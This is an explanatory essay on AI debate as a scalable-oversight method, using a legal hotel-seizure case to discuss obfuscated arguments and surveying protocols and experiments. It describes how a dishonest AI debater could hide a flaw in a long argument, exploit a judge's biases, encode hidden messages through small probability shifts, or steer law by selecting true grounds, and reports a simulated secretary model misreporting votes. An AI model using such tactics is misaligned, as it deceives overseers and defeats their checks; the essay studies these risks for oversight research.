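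Li and colleagues' protocol, from October 2026, avoids that problem. The prover says which subclaims are true and which are false. The opponent can win immediately by showing that the argument's ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion. The opponent needs to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't need to know where the flaw is. If the prover is lying, each pick lands on another lie with probability at least 1/ρ, so a debate through *d* levels catches the prover with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. This guarantee applies to each question separately, so it would be more useful to someone with only one case. Honesty is also each side's best strategy, whatever the other side does.

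If the president's advocate falsely claims that 267 of the 400 rulings support him, 11 random checks have about a 96% chance of exposing him. If he falsely claims 210, it takes 62 checks to have a 95% chance. If an argument has one flaw among 64 necessary steps, it takes 191 debates to have the same chance of finding it, and the judge would be better off reading all 64 steps.

The limit on ρ does not exclude long conjunctions, because an advocate can repeatedly split one in half and keep ρ at 2. The work then comes from the number of levels. A cleverer protocol is unlikely to help. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that can only question the judge needs on the order of ρᵈ answers to find a flaw reliably. They think that doing better might require something like reading the code behind human judgment, which seems implausible.

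A judge may not need two debaters if an argument is stable, meaning that a small fraction of wrong human judgments would not change the result. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that one AI system can prove its answer to a checker who makes only a few spot checks of such an argument. They suggest making arguments stable by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. But their protocol needs a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas Li and colleagues let the prover build the argument as the debate goes on, which is closer to how lawyers work. If the result depends on every judgment being right, a single system has the same problem as two debaters, and the checker has to check everything.

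### Precedents that follow one another

Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists when there are enough independent pieces of evidence. The proof uses majority voting, John von Neumann's old method for correcting errors. They leave open whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell whether they are independent. Precedents may not be independent, because courts are supposed to follow earlier decisions.

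Suppose nine rulings all read a word the same way, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five are wrong is about 0.09%, so the majority is very reliable. Now suppose four of them simply followed an early one, so all five are right or wrong together. The majority is then wrong whenever the early ruling is wrong, which is 10% of the time. A list of the nine rulings would look the same in both cases, but the risk of a wrong majority is more than a hundred times higher in the second.

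Li and colleagues mention an extreme version of this, in which every branch of a large argument ends in the same question to the judge, so the whole argument amounts to one yes-or-no answer. Their proof that long conjunctions take a lot of work to check therefore assumes that all the final questions are different. A set of rulings that repeat one early decision would be easy to check, since the judge would only have to examine that decision, but it would also be much weaker than it looked.

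The July 2026 definition of stability still works when errors are correlated. For a majority of nine true subclaims, ρ is 1.8, so a 10% risk of error in each ruling means at most an 18% risk for the conclusion, regardless of how the errors are related. The 10% in the example is within that limit. If the errors were independent, the risk would be almost zero, so an advocate who wrongly assumes independence will greatly overstate how reliable the conclusion is.

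An estimator can deal with connected rulings by giving a 10% chance that all five are wrong together, but first has to discover the connection. A computer can easily trace which rulings cite which. It is much harder to tell whether a later court would have reached the same result without the early decision, because a court that thought the question through again and one that only felt bound may cite the same precedent in much the same words. The first court's ruling provides some new evidence, while the second's provides very little.

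Courts can also give a reading authority by repeating it, as they did in *MacPherson*, without making it more likely that the original court was right. Debaters should therefore state whether each subclaim is about the original meaning of the text or about what is now settled law. Nine connected rulings may be strong evidence of settled law but weak evidence of original meaning, and a dishonest advocate could win by switching from one claim to the other without saying so.

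### Barnes's reply

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she didn't think the protocol solved the examples she and Christiano had used to introduce obfuscated arguments, or that it should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also found the title *Avoiding Obfuscation* a bit misleading and believed it would be changed. The July 2026 version keeps the title, though the claim in its abstract is only to "mitigate" the problem.

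Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked her why. He thought the result should change most people's minds, since it shows that obfuscation doesn't have to let a dishonest prover win. Barnes replied that she had never seen this as the main problem. A judge can always be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that look the same. An honest prover with one of their long physics arguments would have to find a more stable version or accept very little reward.

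Irving agreed with her first comment. The post says that the work doesn't resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving wanted more experiments with people and better test questions, because he thought later studies had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted judges to be well trained and required to get the right answer very reliably, not just beat some baseline.

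Barnes also understood the 2025 definition of stability to exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate, including conjunctive arguments. The 2026 definition allows these arguments, but it does little to help an honest advocate when the argument is long.

She did see some hope, because the honest debaters in her experiments might have built more stable arguments if they had used more independent lines of evidence. Lawyers do something similar when they offer a court several grounds, each sufficient on its own. The owner's advocate could rely on the ninety-day limit, on the different wording of the treaty clause and on the absurdity of a limit that never takes effect. If any two would be enough, ρ falls from 3 to 1.5. Prover-estimator debate would reward the advocate for finding the extra grounds, which seems worth encouraging. It would help much less when the correct reading can be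 reached only through a long chain of precedents.

Barnes also suggested a protocol that could identify when the debaters would know where any mistake in an argument was. A mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed step in a proof is right. A lawyer may be able to judge quotations and dates this way, but perhaps not the combined weight of 400 rulings.

### A biased judge

All these protocols treat the judge's final answers as the standard of truth. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the 2025 post, asked what happens if people make the same kind of mistake every time, for example by believing claims that sound positive and doubting claims that sound negative. The prover writes the subclaims, so it can word them to exploit such a bias.

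In the hotel case, the president's advocate could mention homeless families in every subclaim. Suppose a sympathetic judge accepts such claims too readily. If the owner's advocate gives her honest probabilities, the judge will contradict them in the last round and she will lose points. If she predicts the judge's answers instead, her probabilities may become inconsistent, because the judge might accept a claim about families and reject the same claim about hotel rooms. The president's advocate can then attack her for this.

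Irving called systematic bias in people's answers a big issue. He thinks of debate as a fast way to estimate the result of a complete examination in which people answer every possible question. Estimating that result faster won't help if biased answers would spoil it. He thought some protocols might resist certain kinds of systematic error, though. Stability gives some protection against a few scattered mistakes, but a bias affecting most subclaims can overturn even a very stable argument. Experimenters have begun to measure such biases in human and AI judges.

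### Winning with the wrong true claims

A judge can also reach the right verdict but come away with a distorted view of the facts. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, but the debater arguing this also aims to make people think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can win using only true evidence, selected to point towards maintenance, and the judge never has to decide what caused the damage.

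They also prove that this can happen in the version of doubly-efficient debate where the writer states probabilities. A debater can shift each probability slightly, in a direction that depends on a hidden message, by too little for an honest opponent to challenge successfully. In their proof, the information that gets through grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the shift. With the protocol's constants, only shifts below 1/2,400 are safe from challenge, so the proved effect becomes large only after millions of rounds. As a defence, they let the opponent challenge a run of small errors in the same direction, which gives the judge more work. That check would not catch a lawyer who chooses among true arguments.

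In law, the choice of grounds can have lasting effects, because later courts may follow the reasons for a decision as well as its result. The hotel owner wins whether the court says that silence never counts as renewal or that no government may seize a hotel for more than ninety days, but the second ruling would cover many cases that nobody had argued. An AI advocate that appeared in thousands of cases could win each one honestly and still move the law towards its own aim by choosing the grounds that served it.

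## What have experiments shown about AI debate and legal argument?

None of the studies reported here tests an obfuscated argument, because none includes a planted flaw that the debaters cannot find. They do show how often judges pick the right side and whether language models can find a faulty step.

### Debates about facts

In 2024, two groups tested debate between language models. Khan and colleagues had models argue about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who answered without help. Kenton and colleagues used weaker models to judge stronger ones, and found that debate beat a single adviser arguing for a randomly chosen answer. Debate reliably beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters could read something that the judge could not. A lie is also easiest to expose in those debates, because the honest debater can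 quote the passage that contradicts it.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people had already made up their minds. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, and recruited 68 judges in the United States, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a claim over three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In others, a single copy argued for an answer that had a 50% chance of being right.

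The judges completed 448 sessions of each kind. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views finished at 71% accuracy after a debate and 56% after hearing one adviser. Sceptical judges finished at 69% and 64%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The single adviser did the most harm when it argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one. Judges kept the right answer in only 49% of those sessions.

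AI judges did about as well as people. GPT-4o judged 69.8% of the debates correctly, and 78.5% when the researchers gave it a human participant's background and beliefs and let the debaters see this information.

The human judges still chose wrongly in about 30% of debates. The accuracy figures don't show why, but the debaters' tactics might. Two language models classified the arguments and agreed that debaters used conflicting evidence on 67% of the claims, but raised inconsistencies or fallacies on only 7% or 8%. So the debaters mostly seem to have argued for their own answer instead of finding the mistake in their opponent's argument. Barnes did the same when she used perpetual motion to argue about the two pipes. This can work when a published paper settles the question, but the judge has to weigh two whole arguments, and we don't learn whether either debater could have identified a false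 step.

### Detective stories and manipulative style

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater can win by exploiting weaknesses in human judgment. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. The judges saw only the debate.

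Each story had one plain debate. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's speeches in one of four ways:

- making the judge rely too heavily on early information
- adding jargon
- making the argument longer
- using logical fallacies, such as false dilemmas and straw men

The researchers made two versions of each change for each side, which gave 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

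The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers rewrote true and false accusations equally often, so this shift had nothing to do with who was right. The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. Those who did chose it 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63%.

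This result is better evidence about judges than about debate. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never replied to the fallacies or the jargon. In a real debate, an honest debater could have pointed out the false dilemma. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so the 8.6 points may overstate the effect of such tactics in general.

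Judges were right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But there were only four stories, and each always used the same order, so the difference may come from the stories themselves.

The fallacies come closest to a planted flaw, but they are easy to locate because the researchers chose seven textbook types and told a model to include them. The participants' explanations may be more useful for designing debates. Participants who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Recursive debate is supposed to end in something equally concrete, but a dispute about a clause's purpose seldom does.

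### How much a better advocate matters

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, measured roughly how much a better advocate helps a side win. They chose fifteen appeals that had divided the real judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides, and twenty model set-ups acted as judges. For each decision, the judge read the facts and one argument from each side, with a different model writing each argument.

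If the quality of the arguments made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time, because the researchers assigned the sides at random. Suttle and Lillis therefore define persuadability as the distance from one half:

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are two advocates' win counts, and *n* is the number of times they met. If one wins 75 of 100 meetings and the other wins 25, *p* is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25.

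Every judge was persuadable to some extent. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

A low score for persuadability can also be a bad sign. Some small models looked hard to persuade when they read both sides, but changed their answers very readily when they read only the side they had first rejected. Suttle and Lillis suggest that these models could not distinguish stronger arguments from weaker ones, and so chose partly at random. Such a judge would not reward an honest debater for arguing better.

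Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments also changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. A litigant could reasonably object to a judge whose decision depends on the order of the briefs.

The researchers found some evidence that legal content matters as well as style. Advocates that had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments won more often than copies of themselves that had not. This held in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. Submissions based mainly on purpose did worse than those based mainly on text, but Suttle and Lillis warn that advocates may turn to purpose when they have no better argument.

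People found the arguments hard to assess too. Two law graduates judged which argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Two research assistants then counted the separate arguments in fifty submissions and reached the same number for only one, because one assistant consistently divided the submissions more finely. This is a practical problem for recursion, since debaters need to agree on what the subclaims are before they can dispute one.

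This experiment could not have revealed a hidden flaw in an advocate's argument. The researchers deliberately chose cases without an agreed right answer, so nobody can say which advocate was defending a wrong reading. The advocates also never replied to each other, so neither had a chance to look for the other's mistakes.

### Giving AI judges the same rules of interpretation

AI judges also disagree about how to read the same rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment behind the 85% disagreement rate that Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss. The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and asked five other models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half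 of the conversations.

Without further instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though not for every rule. A judge with that tendency might help the president's advocate in the hotel case, who needs "renews" to cover more than a formal vote.

He and his colleagues then told all five models to use the same method of interpretation. They tried twelve methods, based on the theories and rules of thumb that lawyers use to read statutes. One was to read a rule narrowly, much as a textualist would, and another was to read it broadly, as a purposivist would.

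The researchers measured disagreement using entropy, which is zero when every judge gives the same answer. For five judges and a yes-or-no question, a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and a three-to-two split has 0.97. They tested the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, and models with no specified method had the highest or nearly the highest entropy on each. Many methods reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule about desiring humanity's benefit.

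In the version of the hotel case where the Assembly passed a budget for the shelters, a panel told to read "renews" narrowly would probably require a formal vote, while one told to read it broadly might accept the budget as a renewal. Either instruction could make the judges more consistent, but they could all agree on a wrong reading. The advocates could then also argue about which method the panel should use.

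He and his colleagues tested one short rule at a time, without debaters or a line of earlier decisions, so there was no long argument in which a flaw could be hidden.

### Finding a faulty step

Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, looked for mistakes inside legal arguments. They gave five models 175 multiple-choice questions from a student guide to US civil procedure, along with the relevant law. One question is about Marla, whose legal home was Montana before she went to Denver for a two-year course, and who might stay afterwards. Many models concluded that her legal home was still Montana because the course would end. But the rule treats people as intending to stay indefinitely if they have no definite plan to leave, so her legal home is Colorado.

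Human readers went through 120 of the models' answers and sorted the faulty steps into three types:

- **Misinterpretation:** The model misunderstands, misapplies or leaves out part of the law or the situation.
- **Irrelevant premise:** The step does not help to answer the question.
- **Factual hallucination:** The model invents facts or contradicts the ones it has.

Misinterpretation was the most common. Warning models about typical errors in advance improved their accuracy by four percentage points at most.

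The best of the five models was GPT-4o, which is now long out of date. It chose the right answer 73.7% of the time, but did so without a faulty step only 44.5% of the time, so about two in five of its correct answers involved faulty reasoning. In an obfuscated argument, by contrast, nearly every step is right but the conclusion is wrong.

The researchers also built an automatic evaluator from several calls to GPT-4o and compared its findings with the human readers'. The evaluator flagged 84% to 91% of the faulty steps and passed 86% to 94% of the sound ones, depending on which model had written the answer. Those answers averaged only about four or five steps. At the same rates, in a 200-step argument with one mistake, the evaluator would probably flag the mistake along with about 12 to 28 sound steps, which would still be a useful shortlist. But these rates are for mistakes that human readers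 had already found, and the evaluator might do much worse on a faulty step that looks right to everyone.

In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate US Supreme Court justices, so that lawyers could practise answering questions. In one test, they planted one of ten types of flaw in the advocate's latest statement, such as a false claim about the law or a confusion between correlation and cause, and checked whether the simulated justice challenged it. The best models did so more than 80% of the time for seven of the ten types. Instructing the models to criticise even minor logical errors improved the results.

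All the models struggled with flaws involving numbers and samples. That is worrying for the hotel case because the president's advocate relies on a claim about what 400 rulings show together, and a false claim of that kind could easily depend on a biased selection or a miscount.

In another test, the simulated justices also usually missed a much cruder problem. When advocates abandoned their own case and argued for the other side, the justices objected less than 10% of the time. A judge who misses that might also miss a dishonest debater switching between two meanings of a word.

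In the moot-court test, each flaw was in the last thing the advocate said, and the researchers knew exactly what the flaw was. A mistake somewhere in 400 rulings would be far harder to notice.

### When the model knows that the answer is wrong

The experiment closest to the honest debater's position comes from *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on problems in mathematics, science and common sense rather than law. When a model got a problem wrong, the researchers told it so and asked it to find its first mistaken step. The model therefore had independent evidence that its conclusion was wrong, but had to locate the mistake itself.

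When the models had written their reasoning as separate steps, they chose a point at or before the first mistake 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 30% to 45% for ordinary continuous reasoning. Choosing a point that was too early counted as a success because the aim was to go back to before any mistake and try again. Models that did so were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer as models that restarted after the first mistake.

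This is somewhat encouraging for recursive debate, which already makes debaters write their claims separately. But the percentages depend on an uncertain standard. Samanta and colleagues asked three other capable models to mark the first mistake, and used the earliest choice when they disagreed. All three picked the same step only 51% of the time, even though the problems were fairly short and had definite answers.

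The models did much worse without the independent route, when they had to judge for themselves whether an answer was wrong. With one self-check in each round of correction, they changed 10.9% of their initially correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only 6.2% of their initially wrong answers.

The researchers could check the answers to all these problems against a key, which legal questions often lack. The models' mistakes were also accidental, not designed by an opponent to be hard to find.

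### Advocates that stop opposing

An experiment on obfuscated arguments needs a dishonest debater that really tries to win. Ricaud and Galushko (2026) found in *Can AI agents make law?* that some models may not really try. They ran 40 simulated assemblies in which language models drafted a constitution for a community of AI agents. In each assembly, one model played all the characters, including an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian. Half of the assemblies also had an adversary called the Hegemon.

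In two of the six model families, the Hegemon voted for every provision. Its opening proposals were already as cooperative as those of the other characters, so they hadn't gradually persuaded it to cooperate. In another family, it voted against 94% of the provisions.

If researchers used one of the cooperative models as a dishonest debater, the honest side might win easily, making debate look safer than it is. To guard against this, they can check whether the dishonest debater defends the wrong answer. The model playing the neutral secretary also needs checking because it favoured the character who spoke first and misreported some votes. An AI adjudicator might make similar mistakes.

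The drafts also contain a gap that the debating models did not fix. Rules about an agent's consent to being changed appeared in 35 of the 40 assemblies, and some of these rules cover restoring an agent to an earlier version of itself. Consent normally assumes that the person who agrees will still exist afterwards, but that may not be true when an agent is restored. Ricaud and Galushko found no clause that addressed whether the earlier version would be bound by what the later one had agreed to.

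This gap resembles the bad step in the hotel case, which applies a rule about treaties to emergencies. The human researchers could identify the gap, so it was not impossible to locate. But it shows that a group of AI advocates can pass over a doubtful legal step even when nobody is trying to hide it.

### Why these tests would miss an obfuscated argument

An experimenter needs a known answer to tell whether the judge was right. Obfuscated arguments can exist for questions with known answers, as the RSA-2048 example shows, but researchers usually choose questions that come with the evidence that settles them. The COVID-19 claims had scientific papers, and the detective stories had clues. An honest debater can often use that evidence to point out what is wrong with a false claim. Similarly, an opponent who reads the same materials may well find a planted mistake.

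Short arguments leave too few places to hide a mistake, since a patient judge can simply check every step.

Average accuracy could also hide a rare but effective trick. With 448 debates and 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, even ignoring that each judge took part in several debates. If the dishonest debater used an obfuscated argument in one debate out of fifty and won each of those debates, accuracy would fall by two points at most, and the researchers would probably not notice.

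The debaters in the studies of COVID-19 claims and detective stories also had little chance to discover the trick, because they only followed instructions. The original plan, though, was to train debaters on the judge's verdicts.

A direct test could use several hundred invented rulings. The researchers would decide in advance how much weight each ruling deserves, so they would know which of two readings is correct. They would tell both advocates the correct reading but not the weights, and have one advocate argue for the wrong reading. Fresh copies of both advocates would then try to identify the false step in each argument. The researchers would keep only the arguments on which the copies did no better than chance. A judge would read these arguments mixed with honest ones of the same length and try to tell them apart, first without a debate and then under each of the newer protocols.

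In such a test, the researchers would fix the weights, which real lawyers argue about, so the results would apply only to legal questions that have a right answer.
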